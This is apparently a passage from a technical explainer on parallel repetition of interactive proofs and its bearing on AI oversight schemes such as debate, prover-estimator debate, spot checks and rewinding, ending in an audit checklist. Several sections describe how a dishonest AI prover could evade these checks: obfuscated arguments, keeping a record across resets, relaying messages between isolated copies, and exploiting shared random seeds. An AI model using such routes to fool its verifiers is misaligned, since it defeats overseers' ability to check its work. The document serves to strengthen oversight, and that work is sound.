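| Copies | Best chance of winning all | If the copies were independent | With entangled particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 5/16 | 1/8 | unknown |
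| 4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 20 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,024 |

For an even number of copies n, the value is 2^(−n/2), so the verifier needs twice as many copies as a simple calculation would suggest. Entanglement helps in a single copy of this game, contrary to an earlier conjecture, but it doesn't help when the number of copies is even.

The tree argument doesn't work here because it assumes that the prover can choose its best move at each position. Alice sees only her own questions, so she doesn't know which position the game has reached. Berman and colleagues compare this with the difficulty for arguments, where the prover must be efficient. In both cases, proving that repetition works requires provers to imitate a successful run of all the copies, but efficient provers lack the computing power and isolated provers lack the information.

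Ran Raz proved that the error of every two-prover game with a value below 1 nevertheless falls exponentially in the end. If one copy has error 1 − δ and the answers are s bits long, then n copies have an error of at most

(1 − δ)^(δ^c·n/s),

where c is a constant and the formula leaves out constant factors. The rate can be very slow if δ is small. If c were 2, for example, a game with δ = 0.01 would need at least 10,000 times as many copies as the formula pⁿ suggests. Feige and Oleg Verbitsky showed that the rate has to depend on the length of the messages.

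Thomas Holenstein simplified the proof in *Parallel repetition* and improved the rate. Better rates are known for special types of games, such as projection games, in which one prover's answer determines the only answer the verifier will accept from the other. Irit Dinur and David Steurer study these games in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013). They replace the value, which may stay the same when a copy is added, with a related quantity that shrinks with every copy.

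Raz's theorem covers only games with two provers. For games with more than two, *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (2026) still lists general exponential decline as a conjecture.

### Choosing how to repeat a protocol

In this table, p is the error of one copy, n is the number of copies and m is the number of exchanges. The rates for arguments hold only until the error becomes negligible.

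| Provers | Soundness | Verifier's coins | Rounds | Verdict on parallel copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Proof | Public or secret | Any number | Safe; the error is exactly pⁿ |
| One | Argument | Public | Any number | Safe; the error falls like pⁿ |
| One | Argument | Secret | Up to 3 | Safe; the error falls like pⁿ |
| One | Argument | Secret | 4 or more | May fail; run the copies in sequence, or let the verifier stop early and expect about p^(n/m) |
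| One | Argument in which the verifiers share a secret key | Secret | Any number | No general guarantee, even in sequence; the error can rise almost to 1 |
| Two, isolated | Proof | Secret | 2 | The error falls exponentially in the end, but may not fall at all from one copy to two |
| Three or more, isolated | Proof | Secret | 2 | Exponential decline is only a conjecture in general |

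## How debate and prover–verifier schemes use many sessions

AI safety researchers have borrowed interactive proofs for scalable oversight, the problem of checking AI work that is too long or difficult for people to check directly. The AI system plays the prover, and a person or a weaker, trusted AI system plays the verifier. Most of these schemes aim for soundness, not secrecy. They use many sessions because the verifier may miss a false claim in a single session, or because it has to question the same model repeatedly.

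### Treating human judgement as an oracle

Suppose a company trains an AI system to write legal contracts. The company must tell the system which contracts are good, but having a lawyer read every page would cost too much. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses this example to explain why the theory treats human judgement as an oracle, which here means a function O that answers questions with yes or no and whose inner workings nobody can see. The verifier may query the oracle, but should need far fewer queries than a full evaluation would take. An oracle can also represent a large database such as the web.

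Nobody can write a program that computes a lawyer's judgement, so a proof that a scheme works can't rely on such a program. The proof must hold for every function O, and complexity theorists say that such a proof relativises. The three-colouring protocol can't be used here, because translating a statement into a graph requires a program that checks the statement. The classical theorems about which problems have interactive proofs don't relativise either. The model also assumes that O always gives the same answer to the same question, which a real lawyer may not.

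Some evaluations can't be shortened. A contract might be acceptable only if all 10,000 of its clauses are. If one clause is bad, a verifier that checks 100 random clauses has a 1% chance of finding it. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no efficient interactive proof handles every computation for every oracle. Designers therefore either add a second AI system or restrict the kind of computation.

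### Debate and hidden errors

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second AI system. In their scheme, called debate, the two systems defend different answers to a question. One splits its answer into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim. In the contract example, the second system points to the bad clause, so one human judgement is enough. Guan, Kalai and colleagues explain in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) that debate can settle any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and that this holds for every oracle. However, debate assumes that one of the debaters is truthful, and the original theorem gives both unlimited computing power.

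A truthful debater with limited computing power may know that an error exists but be unable to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater says that it is, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding it would require factoring the number. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after such arguments had appeared in experiments, and called them obfuscated.

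Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published one solution in 2024, which requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. The judge then needs only one query, but the debaters have to do all the work that splitting the claim was supposed to avoid.

Experiments with language models have given debate moderate support. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes experiments by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser, but only slightly better than when judging alone. Those debaters had not been trained to debate. When Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters, the judge became more accurate, whereas training a single adviser didn't help.

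### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the error

Prover–estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments by changing the second debater's task. This debater, the estimator, doesn't have to find the error. It only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims. It also says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
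3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the truth of all the subclaims.
4. A trusted program draws truth values from this distribution and works out whether they would make the current claim true. The prover gains or loses depending on whether it named the right direction.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2. At the last level, human judgement replaces the estimator's distribution.

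If the estimator gave the current claim probability p, the prover's reward is

ρ^(−k) · s · (v − p),

where v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 otherwise, and s is 1, 0 or −1 for "too low", "about right" or "too high". The number k counts the remaining levels, so the reward grows towards the end. An estimator that gives false probabilities must eventually contradict either itself or the human judge, and an honest prover then wins back more than it has lost.

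In the factoring example, suppose exactly one interval contains a factor, but neither debater knows which. The estimator can assign each of the ten subclaims probability 0.9, on the basis that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with its estimate that the number isn't prime. If a person judged a subclaim at this point, a prover that said "too low" would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of zero.

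The number ρ measures how much the argument depends on individual subclaims. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε. An honest prover that knows all the answers and has such an argument gets an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d is the number of levels. For every dishonest prover, some estimator limits the prover's average payoff to

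(fraction of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

This guarantee is weaker than ordinary soundness in two ways. It is an average over a distribution of questions, so a prover may still win with a false answer to a particular question. The estimator also depends on the prover. Its circuit has size about q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² for questions of length n, and may query the prover at every step. The estimator's computation is therefore moderate compared with the prover's only if q is small and η isn't tiny. But with ρ = 4 and d = 5, the payoff for honesty is 1/4,096, and keeping η to 1% of that makes 1/η² about 1.7 × 10¹¹.

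The theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version instead limits each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong, as above.

The protocol treats the prover as a fixed function of the messages in the current debate, so the prover can't carry information from one debate to the next. At the last level, the verifier also queries the prover for the underlying evidence without giving it any other context from the debate. In practice, this means using a fresh copy of the model, with an input that doesn't show which claim is in dispute.

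### Catching a false claim by random choice

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for every individual question with a simpler protocol. In a version of its example, the first debater claims that a statistical method is justified because most of 99 published papers support it, and says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the method, so the first debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. The second debater doesn't need to know which ones are wrong. It picks one of the 66 papers at random, and the debate continues with a false claim with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four.

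If the first debater had said that 50 papers support the method, a single wrong answer could change the majority, and checking one of the 50 at random would find it only one time in 50. The rules therefore let the second debater win immediately by showing that an argument is too sensitive to individual answers.

The measure of sensitivity, again written ρ, is called fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim i gets a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, chosen so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets weight 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. For a very large number of papers with the same two-thirds majority, ρ is 4.

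The second debater picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the wrong answers form a set whose reversal would change it, so their total weight is at least 1 and the debater picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. This happens at each of the d levels between the original claim and the claims that a person can judge. One run therefore catches a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−d). With five levels of the same form, the bounds are:

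| Argument at each level | Wrong answers needed to change the conclusion | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 99 of 99 in favour | 50 | 1.98 | 1 in 30 |
| Majority vote, 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | 3.9 | 1 in 882 |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 50 | 1 in 312 million |
| All 99 subclaims must be true | 1 | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion |

A single run may therefore provide very little evidence. Li and colleagues repeat the debate about ρ^d·log n times, which lowers the chance of missing a false claim below one over a polynomial in n. In the 66-of-99 case, about 6,090 runs reduce this chance to one in a thousand. Each run ends with one human judgement, so this requires about 6,090 judgements, whereas checking every claim at the bottom would require 9.5 billion. Repetition does not disadvantage an honest first debater, who wins every run.

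The paper doesn't specify whether the runs are sequential or parallel. Its bound for one run holds for any strategy the first debater follows, as long as the second debater makes fresh random choices.

Both debaters do best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does. The second debater needs less ability than in the original scheme, because it only has to understand the structure of the argument and doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. But the first debater has to know the answers to all the subclaims and find an argument with a small ρ. If a true claim has only delicate arguments, an honest debater loses. Prover–estimator debate has the same restriction, and Li and colleagues show that the two protocols cover the same class of problems.

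They also prove that no protocol can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box. If every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ and all the final questions are different, we can randomly choose a set of final answers whose reversal changes the conclusion. Any given answer is in this set with probability at most ρ^(−d), so a checker that asks m questions detects the reversal with probability at most m·ρ^(−d). In the 66-of-99 case, the checker needs at least 706 human judgements to be right 90% of the time.

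### One prover and spot checks

Debate gives the least assurance when we don't know whether any AI system is truthful. Chen and colleagues replace the second debater with a requirement that the computation be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. They argue that this requirement is natural for human judgement, since people make mistakes and a result that depended on a few answers wouldn't mean much. A designer can also make a task more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

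Their most efficient protocol for robust computations works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends a short hash of the list.
2. The prover shows, using an argument by Joe Kilian of the kind that Barak's protocol uses, that it knows a list with this hash that leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

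If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. The spot checks miss all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 0.14. With ε = 0.05, the verifier needs 40 queries, regardless of the list's length.

The theorem gives a soundness error of 1/2 against efficient provers and doesn't cover repetition. A designer may not need repetition, because the verifier can reduce the error by checking more entries in the same session. Apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the error comes entirely from the spot checks. With ε = 0.05, 541 checks would bring the spot-check error below 2⁻⁴⁰.

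Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. These protocols take more rounds and require more work from the verifier. They use existing proofs as components and repeat them in parallel to reduce the error, which is safe because the components are proofs rather than arguments.

If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, the computation doesn't have to be robust and one query is enough. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at a random point. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a false list of answers almost always fails this check. A database can be put into this form, but nobody knows how to do this for human judgement.

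### Saving and restoring the model

Guan and colleagues make single-prover schemes more efficient by letting the verifier rewind the prover. If the prover is an AI model on the verifier's computer, the verifier can do this by saving the model's state and restoring it later. Rewinding is dangerous for a prover with a secret, such as a smart card that a verifier can reset, but the prover here has no secret to protect.

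In their protocol, the prover computes and stores a long encoded record of the computation, and the verifier saves the prover's state. The verifier then asks for one symbol of the record, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The prover never learns which other symbols the verifier has read, so it can't adapt its answers to them. This fixes the record as a commitment would, but without cryptography. The method resembles questioning isolated provers who can't compare questions, and Guan and colleagues prove that the two models are equally powerful.

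For robust computations, the basic protocol has a soundness error of at most 1/3, even against provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier makes on the order of 1/ε oracle queries, and the honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation, plus a smaller term that depends on ε. To reduce the error, the verifier repeats the protocol in sequence and restores the prover to its initial state before each run. The prover is then the same in every run, so 26 runs reduce the error below 2⁻⁴⁰.

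The guarantee fails if the prover has any storage that rewinding does not reset. A model that can write to a shared file or contact another machine could record the verifier's first question and use it when answering the second. The saved state must also include the prover's random coins. The analysis does not count the work of saving and restoring, although every restore of a real model copies its state.

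Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their oracle is a small neural network that takes only six pixels of an image as input and is right about 59% of the time. The computation runs it on many random six-pixel views of one image and reports whether most of its answers favour a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

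A single run had a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries at every size, because the robustness ε stayed near 0.3. With 67 million views, the verifier took 12% as long as the direct computation, but the prover took about 59 times as long.

The experiment measures how much work the protocol takes. It doesn't test whether the protocol catches a cheating model, since the reported runs used honest provers. Guan and colleagues also chose 50 images for which the computation was robust. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority over fixed views with about the same number of queries and no prover. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, or when the computation does more with the answers than count them.

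A second experiment, without an oracle, used rewinding in place of the hash commitments in Flock, an existing proof system. This made the prover about twice as fast, partly because a cheating prover can no longer retry in private. Flock's one-message proofs allow such retries until the prover finds a favourable challenge, so the system has to withstand about 2¹²⁸ steps of work. With rewinding, the verifier sees every attempt, so an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is enough.

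Without cryptography, soundness also doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are computationally hard. Guan and colleagues question whether scalable oversight should rely on such assumptions, now that AI is putting them under increasing scrutiny.

### Provers and verifiers that learn

Hammond and Adam-Day train the verifier instead of fixing its program in advance. In their main example, a powerful model supplies code, and a weaker, trusted model questions the powerful one to decide whether the code meets its specification. The verifier learns which questions to ask by training on examples with known answers. They apply this approach to a small graph problem and to code checking with language models.

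Training changes what soundness means. An ordinary proof limits the verifier's error for every input and every prover. A trained verifier minimises its average or worst error on a set of examples, and its performance has to carry over to new inputs and provers.

The approach builds on prover–verifier games, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021. In these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day show that reaching an equilibrium of such a game may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof, even when a valid proof exists. Their protocol allows many rounds of questions. Another version adds a second prover on a separate channel so the verifier can cross-check parts of the code. This version works only if the provers can't communicate.

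Two further versions aim for statistical zero knowledge, but with a fixed limit on the simulator's error instead of a negligible one. The simulator also has to come from the same set of strategies as the verifier. The single-prover version has three verifiers, which act as the honest verifier, the cheating verifier and the simulator in this definition. All three are neural networks, so a designer can train a simulator instead of constructing one by hand. But success against one trained cheating verifier doesn't show that a simulator exists for every other cheating verifier.

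The definition also covers only one conversation. As in the 1985 definition of zero knowledge, the simulator receives the statement but no record of earlier conversations. This limit matters if a company wants to use such a prover to stop customers from copying its model, because copying a model takes many queries and a customer can keep all the answers.

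## Auditing an oversight scheme that runs many sessions at once

Most theorems about these schemes cover one session, or several in sequence. An overseer who wants to run hundreds of sessions in parallel has to work out which guarantees still hold. The failures cryptographers have found are a useful checklist, although some don't matter for oversight. The last column of this table separates theorems and published arguments from inferences, which apply a result to a scheme the original paper doesn't cover.

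| Possible failure | Effect on an oversight scheme | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping sessions break zero knowledge | Verdicts stay correct, but a model's secrets may leak | Inference |
| Parallel runs of a proof don't reduce the error | Can't happen if the verifier uses fresh coins in each run | Theorem for proofs; inference for debate |
| Parallel runs of an argument don't reduce the error | Possible if the verifier keeps its coins secret | Theorem for some artificial protocols; inference for oversight |
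| Provers carry information between sessions | Guarantees based on resetting or isolating the model no longer apply | Condition of the theorems |
| All runs share a judging error | More runs don't help | Arithmetic; published arguments that such errors are common |

### Secrets worth protecting

Debate protocols such as the one by Li and colleagues guarantee only completeness and soundness. Neither property involves a simulator, so a failure of zero knowledge can't make the judge accept a false claim.

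If a company lets outsiders question a model whose knowledge it wants to protect, they may pool their answers and choose when to open sessions. The company therefore needs a protocol that is zero-knowledge with auxiliary input and under any schedule of sessions. Unless the protocol is also resettable zero-knowledge, only people the company trusts with the model's secrets should be able to rewind it by restoring a saved state.

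The overseer may have secrets too, such as the questions in a hidden test. Zero knowledge doesn't protect them, because it limits only what the verifier learns. For example, a spot check of 40 random answers is likely to find a false one if more than 5% are false. But if the verifier checks the same 40 positions in a later session, the prover knows which answers have to be right, and the verifier may miss the false ones every time. Each session therefore needs a new random sample.

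### Running 293 debates in parallel

Take Li and colleagues' protocol with sensitivity ρ = 4, as for a large two-thirds majority, and d = 3 levels. By their theorem, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 4⁻³ = 1/64. If the errors of n runs multiply, a false claim survives all of them with probability at most

(63/64)ⁿ.

With 293 human judgements (n = 293), the risk falls to 0.99%. With 99 subclaims per claim, checking everything at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgements.

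In parallel runs, the first debater sees the choices in all 293 runs before it splits the next claims, so it can coordinate its answers. Li and colleagues don't discuss this case, but we can infer that the bound still holds. If the second debater follows the protocol, it and the judge together act as the verifier in a single-prover interactive proof. Goldreich proved that when copies of such a proof run in parallel, their error probabilities multiply.

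The numbers show why. A false claim escapes with probability at most 3/4 if one level remains, 15/16 if two remain and 63/64 if three remain. From the top level, the random choice leads to another false claim at least a quarter of the time, so the chance of escape is at most

¼ · 15/16 + ¾ · 1 = 63/64.

For several runs, we multiply the limits for their current claims. The second debater chooses independently in each run, so its choices never raise this product on average, and no answer from the first debater can raise it. The bound therefore holds whatever order the messages are sent in. The 293 runs take six rounds in parallel, instead of 1,758 in sequence.

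The 1% risk applies to a single false claim. The overseer needs 732 runs per claim to keep the chance of accepting even one of 1,000 false claims below 1%.

The bound depends on fresh random choices in each run. If 293 copies of a model play the second debater with the same random seed, and the first debater gives the same answers in every run, the copies all pick the same subclaims. The 293 runs then give no more protection than one, and a false claim may survive with probability 63/64, or about 98%. A trusted program could make these choices instead, since the second debater only has to measure the argument's sensitivity and draw random numbers. For q subclaims, measuring sensitivity can involve up to 2^q sets of answers, but the measurement is easy for simple rules such as a majority vote.

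### Schemes that assume limited provers

Goldreich's theorem doesn't help if a scheme is sound only against efficient provers. Some arguments become no more reliable when run in parallel, so such a scheme needs its own proof. If all the verifier's messages are random strings, the proof may be easy. Håstad and colleagues' theorem on public-coin arguments should still apply when the verifier consults a human judge before deciding, as long as the provers in the proof can consult the same judge. This may cover spot-check schemes such as Chen, Kalai and Xi's, but someone would have to check.

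Prover–estimator debate is harder to extend. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a different estimator for each prover, so an estimator built for one version of a model may fail against the next. Their theorem also assumes that the prover's answers depend only on the current debate, but a prover in many simultaneous debates might base its answers on all of them.

One could treat n parallel debates as a single debate with n times as many subclaims at each level. But the estimator must list a probability for every combination of answers, so its size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per level. If each debate has two subclaims per level, the factor is 64 for one debate and 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, for ten. A better proof might use a separate estimator for each debate, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not give one.

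Repeating a debate does not turn an average guarantee across questions into a guarantee for any one question. The proven guarantee is that, at equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ε = 0.01, the prover may still be wrong on almost 5% of them, and repeating the debate on those questions might not make it any less likely to win.

### Two competing provers

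Long before AI debate, complexity theorists studied competing provers in what are called refereed games. One prover argues that a statement is true, another argues that it is false, and the verifier decides. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits much of what is known about the non-quantum version to Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian. In 1997 they showed that if the verifier talks to each prover privately, one round of questions is enough for any problem solvable with polynomial memory. With polynomially many rounds, such games can settle any problem solvable in exponential time.

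These results concern what a single game can decide. When games are repeated in parallel, the provers may try to correlate the runs, as *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* points out. That paper solved this problem for short quantum games, and *Short Quantum Games* left it open for longer ones. *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* (2010) then gave a theorem for any number of rounds. Suppose one game wrongly rejects a true statement with probability at most c and wrongly accepts a false one with probability at most s. If the verifier accepts only when all k parallel runs accept, these limits become kc and sᵏ.

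The same limits should hold for ordinary debates if the honest debater has a strategy that works against every opponent and uses it separately in each run. If the statement is false, we can again treat the honest debater and the judge as one verifier, so the error probabilities multiply together. If it is true, the honest debater loses each run with probability at most c, so it loses at least one of k runs with probability at most kc. Li and colleagues' protocol provides such strategies for both debaters, but prover–estimator debate doesn't provide one for the estimator.

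Li and colleagues' theorem shows that an honest first debater never loses, so c = 0, if the judge is always right. If the judge instead rules against an honest debater in 1% of runs, independently each time, the debater wins all 293 runs only about 5% of the time. Asking five independent judges about each final claim and taking the majority answer raises the chance of winning every run to 99.7%, but requires 1,465 judgements.

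### Memory and isolation

The theorem by Guan and colleagues covers sequential runs, with the model restored to a saved state before each one. Running copies of that state in parallel on separate machines should also work, because each reply still depends only on the questions in its own run.

Either way, the reset must be complete. Suppose the model claims that a graph with 100 edges has a three-colouring. To test this, the verifier picks a random edge, asks for the colour at one end, restores the model, and asks for the colour at the other end. Neither question reveals which edge the verifier picked, so the model's answers amount to a fixed colouring. If the graph has no three-colouring, at least one edge has the same colour at both ends, and 459 runs will find such an edge with probability above 99%. But if a record of the first question survives the reset, the model can always name a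 different colour for the other end and pass every run.

The verifier could instead put the two questions to two isolated copies of the model. A relayed message would then do the same damage as the surviving record. Isolation can also be more expensive than rewinding. Guan and colleagues convert any rewinding protocol into one with two isolated provers, in which one prover answers all q questions and the other answers a random one of them as a check. A soundness error of ε becomes at most

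1 − (1 − ε)/q.

With ε = 1/3 and q = 100, this limit is 99.3%. Getting it below 1% takes 689 sequential runs, compared with five for the rewinding protocol. Raz's theorem applies only to one-round games, so it doesn't justify running these protocols in parallel when they have several rounds.

Isolated copies of one model share a strategy from the start, so they can also coordinate without communicating, as the players in Feige's game do. This coordination doesn't weaken the bound for the 293 debates, which already allows for the first debater coordinating all its answers.

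### Errors that every run shares

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the judge has a mistaken belief that leads it to accept every false claim the debates reach. The original false claim then survives n runs with probability up to

0.05 + 0.95 · (63/64)ⁿ.

The result is very different if the judge instead misses 5% of false claims independently:

| Runs | Perfect judge | 5% independent errors | 5% chance of a shared error |
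|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.7% | 22.4% | 24.7% |
| 293 | 0.99% | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 3 million | 5.0% |

Another 15 runs are enough to bring the risk back below 1% if the errors are independent, but no number of runs brings it below 5% if the error is shared.

There are good reasons to expect shared errors. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes human biases as highly correlated over time and between judges. If so, replacing one judge with five may help much less than the calculation above suggests. The institute also warns that people may become overconfident if an AI system gives them many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. It lists systematic human error as an open problem for debate.

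A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, describes the extreme case, in which all the evidence depends on one flawed assumption. If 11 pieces of evidence each have a 5% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about six times in a million. If they all share one flaw, the majority is wrong 5% of the time. Checking one piece of evidence at a time can't distinguish the two cases, because each piece has the same error rate in both. The post criticises a construction from the 2025 version of prover–estimator debate that the 2026 version no longer uses, but the arithmetic applies to any majority vote.

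The 5% figure would be hard to measure. A judge's error rate on ordinary questions may understate its error rate in a debate, because a dishonest debater can steer towards questions that the judge gets wrong. Robust computations provide some protection. If a computation tolerates 5% wrong answers, a bias that affects 2% of its questions does no harm.

### How much of the cryptography applies

There is a strong case that most of this theory has little to do with AI oversight. In concurrent zero knowledge, an adversary chooses the order of messages between uncoordinated machines, whereas an overseer can choose the schedule, run the model on hardware the overseer controls, isolate each session and reset the model afterwards. Guan and colleagues' scheme relies on this control, and their implementation needs only one run.

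Many of the known failures are contrived, including those of the password and ciphertext protocols. If a scheme is an interactive proof or a public-coin argument, existing theorems show that parallel repetition reduces its soundness error.

This argument is convincing for Li and colleagues' protocol if the random choices are fresh, and for Guan and colleagues' protocol if the reset is complete. It is weaker for prover–estimator debate and for trained verifiers, which lack theorems of this kind. A guarantee for one session does not by itself guarantee anything about several, and even a contrived counterexample proves this. Other counterexamples, such as Feige's game and the parallel three-colouring protocol, are much more natural.

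Controlling the schedule also doesn't make the sessions independent, because copies of one model can correlate their answers through their common training, and the same judge may decide every session. Failures can arise without anyone planning them. The obfuscated arguments in early experiments arose this way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debates may tend towards them in some settings. Training that rewards a model for its results across many sessions might likewise lead it to link those sessions. This is speculation, but it is a reason to ask for a theorem that covers the way the sessions will run.

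### A checklist for many sessions

1. **State the guarantee for one session.** Find out whether it covers every question or only an average, and whether it covers all provers or only efficient ones. If it is an average, don't expect repetition to make the answer to a particular question more reliable.
2. **List the secrets.** If there are none, ignore zero knowledge. If the model's knowledge is secret, require zero knowledge with auxiliary input under the real schedule, and don't let outsiders reset the model. If the test questions are secret, choose new ones for each session.
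3. **Check the random choices.** They should come from a trusted source, be independent in each session, and stay unknown to the prover until it has committed to its answers.
4. **Find everything that persists between sessions.** If the proof relies on rewinding, restore all of the model's storage. If it relies on isolation, block every channel between the provers. If neither is possible, don't rely on the guarantee.
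5. **Find a repetition theorem that fits.** Parallel runs are safe for proofs with one prover, for public-coin arguments, and for arguments with up to three rounds. For other arguments, run the sessions in sequence or let the verifier stop early at random. For isolated provers, check that the theorem covers the right number of provers and rounds.
6. **For a debate, check the honest strategies.** Each honest debater needs a strategy that works against every opponent. Estimate how often an honest debater would lose a run because of a judging error, and decide how many losses to allow.
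7. **If no theorem fits, change the design.** It may be possible to make more checks within one session. Otherwise, commission a new proof before relying on parallel runs.
8. **Calculate the number of runs.** To reduce the risk to δ in Li and colleagues' protocol, plan for about ρ^d · ln(1/δ) runs. Use a smaller δ if there are many claims to check.
9. **Add the risk of a shared judging error.** If it is already larger than the acceptable risk, spend the effort on better judging or a more robust task instead of more runs.
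10. **Repeat the audit after any change to the model, the judge or the schedule.** In prover–estimator debate, a new prover also needs a new estimator.
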